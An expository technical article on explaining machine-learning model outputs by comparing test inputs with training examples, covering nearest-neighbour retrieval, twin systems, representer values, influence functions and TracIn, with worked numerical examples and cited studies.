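# Witness-based explanations: comparing a test input with a training example to find and fix a model's faults

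## What it means to explain an output by a training example

A witness-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output on one input by comparing that input with a real example from the model's training data. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of an antelope "deer". The explanation pairs the photograph with a training picture that shows an elephant and a small antelope but is labeled only "elephant". Because of that single label, training on the picture pushed down the classifier's score for "antelope" in scenes where a small antelope appears with something large.

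In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) examined a network that classified over 90 percent of unseen animal photographs correctly. It misclassified 15 of 181 test antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The researchers ranked the training images by how much each one raised or lowered the network's scores. For all 12 antelopes, the same four images were among those that lowered the scores most. These four images contained antelopes but were labeled as other animals, such as zebra or elephant.

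A designer, meaning anyone who can change the system's data, labels, features, training or architecture, learns from this that the labelling is at least partly at fault. Yeh and colleagues suggested training the network to give several labels to one picture, or removing pictures that would confuse a person too. They also predicted that the network would have classified most of the training antelopes it got wrong as deer. It misclassified 8 of the 863 antelope training images, 6 of them as deer. This is weaker support than it seems, because the resemblance between antelopes and deer would produce the same pattern by itself. The four images help explain why "antelope" scored low, but why "deer" beat every other animal needs a separate explanation.

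### Training sets, loss, gradients and embeddings

A training set is a collection of examples, each with an input and a label, which is the answer the model should give. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the label is usually the next word or piece of a word. A test input is one the model was not trained on. The model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the loss measures how badly the model does on an example with its current parameters. For a picture labelled "elephant", the loss is low when the model gives "elephant" a high score, and high otherwise.

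The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A training example affects the model only through these steps, so many methods for tracing an output back to the training data use gradients.

A neural network turns a picture into successive lists of numbers before producing an output. Any of these lists can serve as the picture's embedding. If two pictures have embeddings that are close together, the network treats them as similar, even if a person wouldn't.

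### Supporting, opposing and cross-class witnesses

A witness is a real training example shown beside a test input to account for the model's output. A supporting witness counts in favour of the output, because it resembles the test input or because training on it pushed the model towards that output. An opposing witness counts against the output. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) gives a simple example of supporting witnesses, in which a network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0 and the nearest training images are 6s mislabelled as 0s.

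Yeh and colleagues gave the distinction an exact form. They considered a network whose last layer has settled, under a penalty on large weights, at a point where the gradient is zero. The score for a class is then a sum with one term for each training example:

score(test input) = Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ · f)

Here f is the test input's embedding in the last hidden layer and fᵢ is that of training example i. The dot product fᵢ · f multiplies the embeddings entry by entry and sums the results, so it tends to be large when they are alike. The weight αᵢ equals −1/(2λn) times the rate at which the loss on example i changes with its score for the class, where n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. The weight is positive if a higher score would lower the loss and negative if it would raise the loss. An example therefore needs both a sizeable weight and a similar embedding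 to matter much. For a photograph of a rhinoceros, the strongest negative terms came from training images of elephants and zebras that looked rather like it.

A witness's sign is always relative to a particular class. The elephant picture opposes "antelope", the correct answer, and so helped the model predict "deer" by reducing support for a competing class. It is also a cross-class witness, meaning a similar training example whose label differs from the class predicted for the test input. Opposing witnesses are often cross-class too, as with the rhinoceros, but an example's label alone does not determine its sign.

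In the broad sense, a comparative explanation is any explanation that works by comparing a test input with a witness. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) uses "comparative" only for examples from different but similar classes, and "normative" for examples from the same class. Lawyers in common-law systems use both kinds, citing precedents with the same outcome and precedents with similar facts but different outcomes.

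"Witness" is not a standard term in machine learning, where most papers use the terms example-based, case-based or similarity-based explanation. It comes from database research. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) defines a witness as a set of input records that is sufficient for a given record to appear in the result of a query. In its example, a query looks for travel agencies that offer boat tours. One agency, BayTours, offers two, so its entry in the result has two witnesses, each made up of the agency's record and one of the tour records. Deleting either tour alone leaves BayTours in the result. A training example is hardly ever sufficient for a model's output in this strict sense, but there can be similar redundancy. Removing one example may not change the output if others support it, which makes it harder to say which example caused the output.

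### Resemblance and cause

Showing that a training example caused a model's output requires different evidence from showing that the example resembles the input. When the example and the input are displayed together, it is easy to mistake resemblance for causation.

Finding a training example that resembles the test input takes only a measure of distance and a search through the training set. *Comparables XAI* (2026) describes how the user then reasons that two cases with similar attributes should have similar predictions, and perhaps similar true values. With several examples, the user can average them, giving the closest ones more weight.

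To say that a training example caused an output is to make a counterfactual claim. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) frames the question as how the model's behaviour would have changed if the example had not been in the data. The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without the example and comparing the results. Repeating this for every example behind a large model takes far too much computation, so researchers estimate an influence score instead, commonly with a technique called influence functions. This family of methods is called training data attribution.

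An example can resemble the input closely and have had almost no effect of its own. If the training set held twenty near-copies of the misread 6, all labelled "0", removing one would probably change nothing, for the same reason that BayTours survives the loss of one tour. An example can also affect an output without resembling the input. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows the training examples that two influence methods ranked first for outputs of a 70-billion-parameter language model. One output answered an English puzzle about finding a rectangle on a grid. The example that the older method ranked first was a request in Portuguese for a C++ function that computes least common multiples. No measure of topical resemblance would have picked that example, though nobody retrained the model to see whether it mattered.

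Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) make a related distinction for text in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A source corroborates an output if it supports the content, and contributes to it if training on the source influenced the model. If a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, an astronomy page with the same figure corroborates the answer even if the model never trained on that page. Worledge and colleagues point out that corroboration is little help in correcting the model when its answer is wrong.

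Some developers claim only that the training examples they retrieve resemble the model's output. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model they built that retrieves the training texts most similar to its output. Under the heading "Similarity not causation", they say they do not measure influence. They do require that the similarity come from the representation that feeds into the model's predictions, rather than from an outside measure.

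Dodge (2022), in *Position*, goes further and would drop such explanations for most models. In his view, showing similar cases is sound only when the model decides by looking up nearest neighbours, and misdescribes how any other model reaches its decision. He cites his earlier study, in which explanations took the form "the training set held ten people identical to this defendant, and six of them reoffended". For 16 percent of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the predicted label, so the explanation contradicted the model's decision.

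The objection is strong when distance is measured in the raw features, but weaker when the comparison uses the model's own embedding. At least for the last layer, the sum that Yeh and colleagues derived is in effect a weighted vote among training examples. But it treats the embeddings as fixed, so it leaves out how the training images shaped them.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that, in recent studies of large language models, influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effect of actually removing or reweighting the data. *Concept Influence* (2026) adds that scoring the training set against a single test example biases the ranking towards training examples with similar wording and syntax. An influence ranking may therefore partly reflect resemblance, and it takes a further test to establish that a high-scoring example caused the output.

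### Heat maps and invented inputs

A heat map, or saliency map, marks the parts of an input that mattered most to the output. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, mention maps of cancer images that highlighted the name of the hospital. Such a map accurately reflects a faulty model and shows a designer which feature to worry about, but it doesn't show how the model came to use the hospital's name as a clue. A witness could show this if it were a training scan with the same name on it and a diagnosis of cancer.

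Heat maps also have problems. Madsen and colleagues note that maps computed from gradients measure the response to a tiny change in a feature, while people usually want to know what would happen if the feature were gone. Methods that blank out the feature tend to give the model an input unlike anything it met in training, so the response may be a poor guide to the feature's real role. A witness avoids this problem because it is a genuine input, but it doesn't show which part matters. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) gives the example of two objects that are both red and round: a person may credit the colour when the model used the shape.

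A counterfactual input is an altered version of the test input for which the model gives a different output. Dodge quotes the example "Had this person been between 30 and 39, the prediction would have been reoffending." Many methods generate such inputs artificially. For images, this usually requires a second neural network, which may produce implausible pictures. A counterfactual shows where the model's decision boundary lies, the line at which its output changes. Poché and colleagues observe that it does not show how changing the training data would move that line, which is what a designer wants to know.

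One can also use a training example as the counterfactual, choosing the nearest one for which the model's prediction differs from its prediction for the test input. This resembles a cross-class witness, except that a cross-class witness is chosen by its label rather than by the model's prediction for it. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) treats the tasks separately and looks only for small sets of training examples, from one to 25, that support the prediction.

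### Origins in case-based reasoning

Explaining by past cases comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting the solutions of old ones. The standard cycle is to retrieve the most similar case, reuse its solution, revise it to fit, and retain the result for next time. Such a system reasons from the case it retrieves, so showing that case is a fair explanation of its solution.

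Neural networks do not make predictions by looking up similar cases, but Caruana and colleagues proposed explaining them with similar cases in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* (1999). Their network predicted deaths from pneumonia. For a new patient, they took the activations of the network's hidden layer (now called an embedding), computed the distance to every patient in the training set, and offered the closest as the explanation. Keane and Kenny, who traced this history, found no detailed results or user trials in the paper.

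A South Korean group around Shin and Park developed a similar scheme at about the same time. They measured how much the network's predictions changed when they set an input feature to zero, and used these sensitivities as weights in the search for neighbours. Later surveys mostly cite only Caruana and colleagues, although Keane and Kenny consider the Korean work arguably more complete. Work on the idea then grew slowly. Keane and Kenny found only 34 papers among 1,102 search results, describing 21 distinct systems, that paired a neural network with a case-based system to explain the network.

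### Designers and everyone else

Some of this early work, such as Nugent and Cunningham's *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (2005), aimed to persuade users who were reluctant to accept a prediction from a system they could not inspect. Nugent and Cunningham valued real cases as evidence that nobody would dispute. They also report an argument by Doyle and colleagues that a case between the query and the decision boundary can be more convincing than the nearest case, because if this more marginal case belongs to the class, the query surely does too.

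An explanation that merely convinces is of little use to a designer. The mislabelled 6s are valuable because they cast doubt on the output, and the developers of a system meant to reassure users would have good reason to omit them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020) lists four purposes of explanation: to justify decisions, to control a system by finding its flaws, to improve it, and to discover new knowledge. Designers are concerned with control and improvement, while someone refused a loan mainly needs the justification or grounds to contest the decision.

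Gilpin and colleagues illustrate the split with a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to refine the system and so needs to know how the car interpreted its inputs. The passenger may only need to know that the car was saving a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. An explanation made for one of them is of little use to the others.

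Whether someone should have access to the records also depends on their role. Dodge imagines a robot that botches a delivery to Alice, and asks whether she should be able to see records of earlier deliveries. This is doubtful if she is a customer, since the records concern other people and may identify them even without names, but the request seems much more reasonable if she is a developer.

The designer's largest advantage is being able to change the pair and see what happens. A loan applicant who is shown a similar past customer cannot relabel that customer and retrain the model. Yeh and colleagues could have relabelled their four pictures, retrained the network and counted how many of the 12 antelopes it still classified as deer, but they did not go beyond the suggestion.

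## Choosing a witness by similarity

A designer can search for the training example most similar to the test input without retraining the network. The search works for any network whose internal activations the designer can read.

### Retrieving the nearest examples

The designer first runs every training example through the trained network and stores the resulting embeddings. This is slow, but it happens only once. The designer then embeds the test input with the same network, measures its similarity to every stored embedding, and sorts the training examples from most to least similar. The top k examples, called the test input's k nearest neighbours, serve as witnesses.

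Three measures are common. If u is the test input's embedding and v is a training example's, they are:

Euclidean distance: ‖u − v‖ = √Σⱼ (uⱼ − vⱼ)²

Inner product, or dot product: u · v = Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ

Cosine: (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of v · v. Two embeddings are similar if their distance is small, or if their inner product or cosine is large.

Suppose the test input has the embedding (1, 0) and there are two candidates, a = (0.9, 0.1) and b = (3, 1.5). The distance is 0.14 for a and 2.5 for b. The cosine is 0.99 for a and 0.89 for b. Both measures therefore rank a first. But the inner product is 0.9 for a and 3 for b, so it ranks b first, purely because b's vector is longer.

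Distance and cosine can disagree too. A third candidate at (2, 0) would have a cosine of exactly 1, which is better than a's, but its distance of 1 would be no better than a's. If the designer rescales all the embeddings to the same length, the three measures give the same ranking, because ‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v).

The inner product is a poor measure of resemblance because one training example with a long embedding can rank first for many unrelated test inputs. It does belong in the sum that Yeh and colleagues derived, where a training example with a long embedding adds more to the score. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared the measures using embeddings from the last hidden layer. On average, the top example belonged to the predicted class 58 percent of the time with the inner product, 88 percent with distance and 89 percent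 with cosine.

Ranking training examples by similarity always returns a nearest one, even if none is close to the test input. Poché and colleagues warn that where the data are sparse, the retrieved example may be too far from the test input to be relevant. A large distance is useful to a designer because it suggests that the training data lack a kind of case, but the designer can see this only if the display includes the distance.

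### Choosing the layer

The designer must also choose which layer's embeddings to compare. Comparing raw inputs instead of embeddings would give the same witness for every model, including an untrained one.

In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) ran the search at each of the 20 convolutional layers of ResNet18, a widely used image classifier. For a test photograph of a blue car on a white background, the first few layers returned images with similar colours and textures but little similarity in shape. Layers 7, 9 and 14 returned cars with similar bonnets, headlights and visible tyres. Layers 18 to 20 returned looser matches, some of which looked unlike the photograph but still showed wheels and the general shape of a land vehicle.

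The choice of layer matters for diagnosis. A designer who suspects that the model relies on background colour might find that the nearest neighbours all have white backgrounds. If the embeddings came from an early layer, this is hardly evidence of a fault, because early layers respond to colour and texture anyway. The same finding in a late layer would be more worrying.

Dong and colleagues also let the k neighbours vote on the class with equal weights, and compared the vote's accuracy with the network's. The layer mattered much more than k. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, embeddings from layers 16 and 19 gave about the same accuracy as ResNet18, and k = 10 seemed the best compromise between accuracy and a short explanation. At layer 15 accuracy dropped sharply, and the car's neighbours came from several other classes. On handwritten digits and pictures of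 clothing, the middle layers gave the highest accuracy, often higher than the network's.

If a vote among middle-layer neighbours corrects an error that the network makes, those neighbours don't explain the error. Dong and colleagues measured how often the vote was right, but an explanation needs the vote to match the network's output, even when that output is wrong. They also took the visible tyres in all ten neighbours of the car as a sign that tyres are critical to the classification, but most photographs of cars show tyres anyway.

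### Twin systems

*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) describes twin systems, which pair a network with a separate nearest-neighbour system that uses the same training data. The network makes the prediction and the nearest-neighbour system explains it. The search for neighbours uses weights extracted from the network, so the features that matter to the network's output count for more. If a network prices houses mainly by location, the search should prefer a house in the same area to one with the same floor space. Kenny and Keane measured success by how well the nearest-neighbour system agreed with the network.

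Kenny and Keane weight each feature by its contribution to the output. When only one layer separates the features from the class scores, the contribution of feature j is

cⱼ = hⱼ wⱼ

where hⱼ is the feature's activation and wⱼ is the weight connecting it to the predicted class. The search then compares the lists of contributions instead of the activations.

Suppose a model has two features, with weights 0.1 and 2 for the predicted class, and the test input has activations (1, 1). Two training examples with the same predicted class have activations p = (1, 0.5) and q = (0.2, 1). The distance between activations is 0.5 for p and 0.8 for q, so p is nearer to the test input. The contributions, weight times activation, are (0.1, 2) for the test input, (0.1, 1) for p and (0.02, 2) for q. The distance between contributions is 1 for p and 0.08 for q, so q is much nearer, because q differs from the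 test input only in a feature that hardly affects the score.

With several layers in between, there is no single weight to use, so Kenny and Keane estimated the contributions with methods developed for saliency maps. The best of these was DeepLIFT, which passes the class score back through the layers and divides it among the features. A free software version, documented in DEEL's *COLE*, instead multiplies each activation by the gradient of the score. For a single linear layer, this is the same as multiplying by the weight. Poché and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether saliency methods capture a network's internal process. Any error in these methods carries over to the choice of witness.

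To test the weights, Kenny and Keane counted how often the nearest-neighbour system gave the same output as the network. For small networks on seven tabular datasets, average agreement was 91.1 percent without weights, 94.4 percent with Shin and Park's older sensitivity weights, and 99.0 percent with DeepLIFT contributions. For image networks, agreement rose from 84.9 to 99.6 percent.

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, take this agreement as evidence that the twin has captured the network's decision process. That conclusion seems too strong. Kenny and Keane removed the training examples that the network misclassified, so every remaining label matched the network's output. They also computed each example's contributions for the class that the network assigned to it, which by itself tends to group examples by predicted class. Under these conditions, high agreement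 shows that the twin reproduces the network's outputs, but it is much weaker evidence that the neighbour shown reflects how the network reached a particular output.

Keeping the misclassified examples lowered the agreement but did not noticeably change the ranking of the methods. A designer should still keep them, because a wrong label is one reason a network may fail to fit an example.

Comparing a test input with its witness can also fail to show which repair is needed. The misread 6 described earlier came from a twin system, and its neighbours might be 6s mislabelled as zeros. But *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes them as zeros that look very like cursive 6s. If so, the labels are correct and changing them would do harm. To settle this, someone would have to check how the images got their labels.

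### The nearest example with a different label

To find a cross-class witness, the designer goes down the same ranking and skips every example whose label matches the predicted class. The first remaining example is the nearest unlike neighbour. For a handwritten 4 that the network classified correctly, Kenny and Keane found that the nearest unlike neighbour was a 9. A stroke across the top of the 4 could turn it into a 9, and a heat map showed that the gap there was the strongest evidence for "4".

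Poché and colleagues describe KLEOR, a method by Cummins and Bridge that shows the nearest unlike neighbour together with an example of the predicted class that lies between that neighbour and the test input. The two examples give only a rough idea of where the decision boundary runs, since a straight line between them may cross it more than once.

In many datasets, even the nearest unlike neighbour may differ from the test input in several features, any of which could account for the different label. Keane and Smyth avoid this by looking for pairs of training cases that have different outcomes but differ in at most two features. They take the pair nearest to the test input and apply its difference to the test input. For time series such as heartbeats, the Native Guide method starts from the nearest unlike neighbour and uses a heat map to find which stretch of the signal to alter. Both methods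 produce an invented input, which may be what a user wants, but a designer looking for faults in the data would do better to keep the real examples that the method started from.

### Models that predict from their witnesses

Dodge's objection applies to all these methods, because the search finds the witness by a different process from the one the network uses to reach its output. One response is to build a model that decides by comparing cases.

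Card, Zhang and Smith (2019) did this in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*. They kept the layers that produce the embedding and removed the softmax, the usual final step that turns class scores into probabilities. In its place, every training example votes for its own label, with a weight that shrinks as its distance from the test input grows:

P(class k) = Σ w(h, hᵢ) over examples labelled k / Σ w(h, hᵢ) over all examples

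w(h, hᵢ) = exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖²)

Here h is the test input's embedding and hᵢ is that of training example i. With the embeddings from the first worked example, a has a weight of 0.98 and b a weight of 0.002. If these were the only training examples, with a labelled "cat" and b labelled "dog", the model would give "cat" a probability of 99.8 percent.

During training, the model predicts each example from the others in the same small batch, and the gradient steps adjust the embedding to make these predictions more accurate. Each pass through the data took about 50 percent longer than in ordinary training. Card and colleagues compared this kind of model with an ordinary network on nine datasets of tables, images and text. On eight of them, the accuracies were within 0.3 percentage points of each other. On the ninth, a dataset of forest cover types, accuracy fell from 77.4 to 76.0 percent. Card and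 colleagues call the results indistinguishable apart from this one, although the ordinary network was slightly more accurate on all nine.

The weights also show when a prediction has little support. One test image showed wide-legged trousers, which are rare in the training data. The model classified it correctly and the nearest images looked similar, but their weights were low. The class probability can hide this because it is divided by the total weight, so it can be high even when every weight is small. A designer should look at the weights themselves, which in this case pointed to a gap in the data.

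Wrapper boxes need even less change to the model. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) trained language models as usual, took the embeddings from the layer before the output, and used them as input to a simpler classifier. This was either a vote among the five nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, a decision tree, or L-means, which divides the training set into clusters and assigns the label of the nearest cluster. The tasks were to detect toxic statements and to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

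With three language models, the nearest-neighbour vote changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.0 percentage points. The largest loss for any wrapper was 2.8 points, with L-means. In the toxicity task, accuracy can stay high even when a model misses many toxic statements, because harmless statements outnumber toxic ones three to one. With DeBERTa, the original network caught 73.9 percent of the toxic statements, the nearest-neighbour vote 68.3 percent and the decision tree 62.1 percent, even though accuracy barely changed.

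Su and colleagues also tried four larger language models from 2023 and 2024, and the wrappers did much better than the models' own answers. The comparison favours the wrappers, because they learned from labelled examples and the models had only a prompt. To get good results, Su and colleagues first fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the embeddings and used its scores as the wrappers' features. This is a problem for anyone who wants witnesses, because two texts then count as neighbours if the regression scores them alike, even if they have nothing else in common.

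A wrapper's explanation is faithful to the wrapper but does not describe the original network, which may give a different output for the same input. A designer therefore gets the full benefit only by deploying the wrapper in place of the network's last layer. Even then, the embedding remains unexplained. Card and colleagues concede that their own model has this limitation, since the user can see how much weight each training example had but not why.

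### How many examples to show

If a model's prediction uses n training examples and the explanation shows m of them, the explanation is complete only when m = n. Su and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off between accuracy, faithfulness and brevity. Using many examples and showing them all overwhelms the reader, while showing only a few of them leaves out part of the reasoning. Using only a few examples and showing them all may reduce accuracy.

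The nearest-neighbour vote is easier to explain completely than L-means. Five examples are a complete explanation of its prediction, and early trials with k between 1 and 9 gave fairly similar results. On the toxicity task, L-means sorted the training set into two clusters, of 5,180 and 1,800 statements, so a complete explanation of a single prediction would contain at least 1,800 statements.

The weighted averaging model uses the whole training set for each prediction. Card and colleagues checked how often the nearest few examples alone would have produced the same label. With only the nearest one, agreement with the full model ranged from 76 to 98 percent across the nine datasets. With ten, it was at least 98 percent on five datasets, but 85 percent on questions from a programming website and 77 percent on forest cover. With 100, agreement on forest cover was still only 83 percent. The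 number of witnesses an explanation needs thus depends heavily on the data, and a designer can measure it this way before choosing a display.

Cutting the list short can also produce an explanation that contradicts the output. One test statement in the toxicity data was an argument that government should not provide services for people who cannot help themselves. It was labelled "harmful", but the nearest-neighbour vote classified it as benign. The nearest training example was almost the same argument and was also labelled "harmful". In such cases, Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest neighbours whose majority agrees with the prediction. That would make the explanation more coherent for a user, but it could hide the example a designer most needs to see, which here is the nearest neighbour, because it had the right label and was outvoted.

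Showing every example that voted does not show how much the output depends on them. Su and colleagues removed supporting examples, nearest first, until the vote changed. Removing the five displayed examples is often not enough to change the vote, because the next nearest examples replace them. The median number of removals was 211 on the toxicity task and about 78 on the sentence task. The embedding stayed fixed, as in the sum that Yeh and colleagues derived, so these counts leave out any effect the removed examples had on it.

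## Choosing a witness by its effect on training

Leave-one-out retraining measures the whole effect of a training example, including its effect on the embedding, but each example needs its own run, so ranking the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a statistical technique from the 1970s to estimate all of these effects from a single trained model.

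### The influence function

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z, and n for the number of training examples. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

At the minimum, the gradient ∇R(θ̂) is zero. We first give one training example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. Setting ε to −1/n removes the example by cancelling its share of the average.

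The second step is to find how far the minimum moves. Call the shift Δ. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum too:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

If Δ is small, the first term is about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, whose entries give the rate at which the slope for one parameter changes as another parameter changes. The second term is about ε∇L(z, θ̂), because the part that depends on Δ is a product of two small numbers. Solving for the shift gives

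Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

where H⁻¹, the inverse of H, undoes multiplication by H. Koh and Liang interpret this factor as the resistance of the other training examples. If moving the parameters in some direction would hardly raise the loss on the rest of the data, a small push from z moves them a long way.

The third step carries the shift over to the test input. A small shift changes the test loss by about the dot product of the shift and the gradient of the test loss. With ε = −1/n, this gives the influence score:

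change in test loss on removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The ᵀ turns the first gradient from a column into a row, so the product is a single number. If the score is positive, removing z would raise the test loss, so z is helpful; if it is negative, z is harmful. (Some papers use the opposite sign.) A designer investigating an error normally computes the test loss with the correct label. The harmful examples are then the ones that pushed the model towards its wrong output, so they are supporting witnesses for that output.

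For a model with p parameters, H has p² entries, too many to write out for a large network. Koh and Liang therefore approximate H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂) once for each test input without forming H, and then take one dot product per training example.

### A worked example

Suppose a model with one parameter, y = θx, is trained on three examples (x, y): (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 5). With the loss ½(y − θx)², the best fit is θ = Σxy / Σx² = 12/6 = 2. For the test input x = 1, the correct answer is 1, but the model predicts 2.

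A nearest-neighbour search returns (1, 1), which is identical to the test case and harmless, but the fault comes from (2, 5). The gradient of the loss on an example is −(y − θx)x, which is −2 for (2, 5) and 1 for each (1, 1) and for the test case. The Hessian is the average of x², which is 2. Removing (2, 5) shifts θ by an estimated (1/3)(1/2)(−2) = −1/3, and since the test gradient is 1, the estimated change in the test loss is also −1/3. Removing either (1, 1) instead gives +1/6 for both estimates. By influence score, (2, 5) therefore has the largest effect and is the only harmful example.

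Retraining without (2, 5) gives θ = 1, a shift of −1, so the estimate has the right sign but only a third of the right size. It is too small because the Hessian still includes (2, 5). The sum Σx² = 6 measures how strongly the data constrain θ, and (2, 5) contributes 4 of it. Removing the example leaves 2, so the same gradient moves θ three times as far. An example's share of the sum is called its leverage, which here is 4/6. Dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage gives −1/3 ÷ 1/3 = −1, the exact shift.

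Correcting the label from 5 to 2 also gives θ = 1. The designer can estimate the effect of a new label by replacing the example's gradient in the shift formula with the new gradient minus the old one. The gradient for (2, 2) is 4, so the estimated shift is −(1/3)(1/2)(4 + 2) = −1. This is exact without any correction, because relabelling leaves x, and so the Hessian, unchanged. Since removal and relabelling give the same model here, the designer has to find out where the 5 came from to know which is right.

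Koh and Liang planted a comparable fault in real data. They trained a logistic regression on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. They deleted 20 of the children who were not, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not reveal the fault, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a patient as a child. But when they computed influence scores for one misclassified child, the four remaining training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

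### How accurate the estimates are

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply the leverage correction to logistic regression. Their leverage for example i is

hᵢ = ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ) xᵢᵀ H⁻¹ xᵢ

where ŷᵢ is the predicted probability and H is now the sum over the training examples rather than the average. They took five datasets of images, emails and sounds, removed groups of 0.1 to 5 percent of the training examples, and retrained. The ordinary estimates were usually too small, while the corrected ones mostly fell close to the true effects. The two agreed when there were many more training examples than parameters, since no single example then has much leverage.

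A designer looking for a witness needs the estimates in the right order more than at the right size. Dividing by 1 − h always enlarges an estimate, but it can change the order only when leverage varies between examples. In the task of telling cats from dogs, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the uncorrected estimates did not put the removed groups in the right order. A high-leverage example is easy to overlook because training has already moved the model's prediction towards its label. A model fitted without (2, 5) would miss its label by 3, but the influence score uses the error of the model fitted with it, which is only 1.

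Neural networks raise further difficulties, because the derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

- A network has many minima. Influence functions describe small moves around the present one, whereas retraining from the original starting point may end at another.
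- To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a small constant λ to its diagonal, called damping. This acts as a penalty on moving away from the present parameters.
- Training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, so part of what retraining changes is simply the effect of training for longer.
- The derivation replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The method that approximates H⁻¹ makes errors of its own.

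The first three accounted for most of the mismatch in the neural networks they tested. Bae and colleagues then defined the question that influence functions do answer, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. Its value is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ D(new output on i, present output on i) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₚ‖²

where θₚ is the present set of parameters and D is a measure, built from the loss function, of how far an output has moved. In other words, the trained network gets worse at the example z while its other outputs and its parameters stay as close as possible to what they were.

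For five networks trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues removed randomly chosen training examples one at a time and compared the estimated change in test loss with the actual change. The correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 when they retrained from the original starting point, so the estimates did not reliably predict the effect of retraining. It ranged from −0.28 to 0.51 when they continued training from the trained parameters, and from 0.81 to 0.99 when they used the proximal response function.

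Koh and Liang earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 between estimated influence and the effect of retraining for a small network. But they tested only the 100 examples with the largest estimated influence, and they started retraining from the already trained parameters. Both choices make agreement easier, since removing a random example often changes so little that the noise of retraining may hide the effect.

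Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately measure something other than the effect of retraining from scratch without an example. What they measure may well be more relevant for explaining the output of one particular trained network, because it holds the rest of the network fixed. It is less useful to a designer who plans to delete the witness and retrain from scratch, since the score is then poor evidence that the error will go away.

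### Other ways to assign an effect

Yeh and colleagues' sum, whose terms they call representer values, can be computed without the Hessian. The sum requires a network trained with a penalty on large weights. If a network was trained without that penalty, they train a new last layer to imitate its original outputs. On CIFAR-10 this training took about 7 seconds, after which each test image took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions.

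The terms do not estimate how removing an example would change the prediction. Adding a penalty of 0.01θ² to the three-point example changes θ to 1.98. The prediction for the test input is then the sum of 34.7 from (2, 5) and −16.3 from each of the two (1, 1) examples. These terms correctly show which example pulled the prediction up. But removing (2, 5) would lower the prediction by about 1, not 34.7, because the terms for the other two examples would also change.

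TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the course of training. Each time a training step uses an example, TracIn credits the example with the resulting drop in the test loss. If every step used a single example, the credits would add up exactly to the total drop in test loss between the start and end of training. Recording every step is impractical, so Garima and colleagues use checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers save during training:

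TracIn(z, z_test) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(z_test, θₜ)

Here θₜ is the set of parameters at checkpoint t and ηₜ is the step size. The dot product is positive when a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers the test loss. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

TracIn does not require training to reach a minimum. It also handles duplicates, such as the twenty near-copies of the misread 6, better than leave-one-out retraining does, because it attributes part of the effect to each copy.

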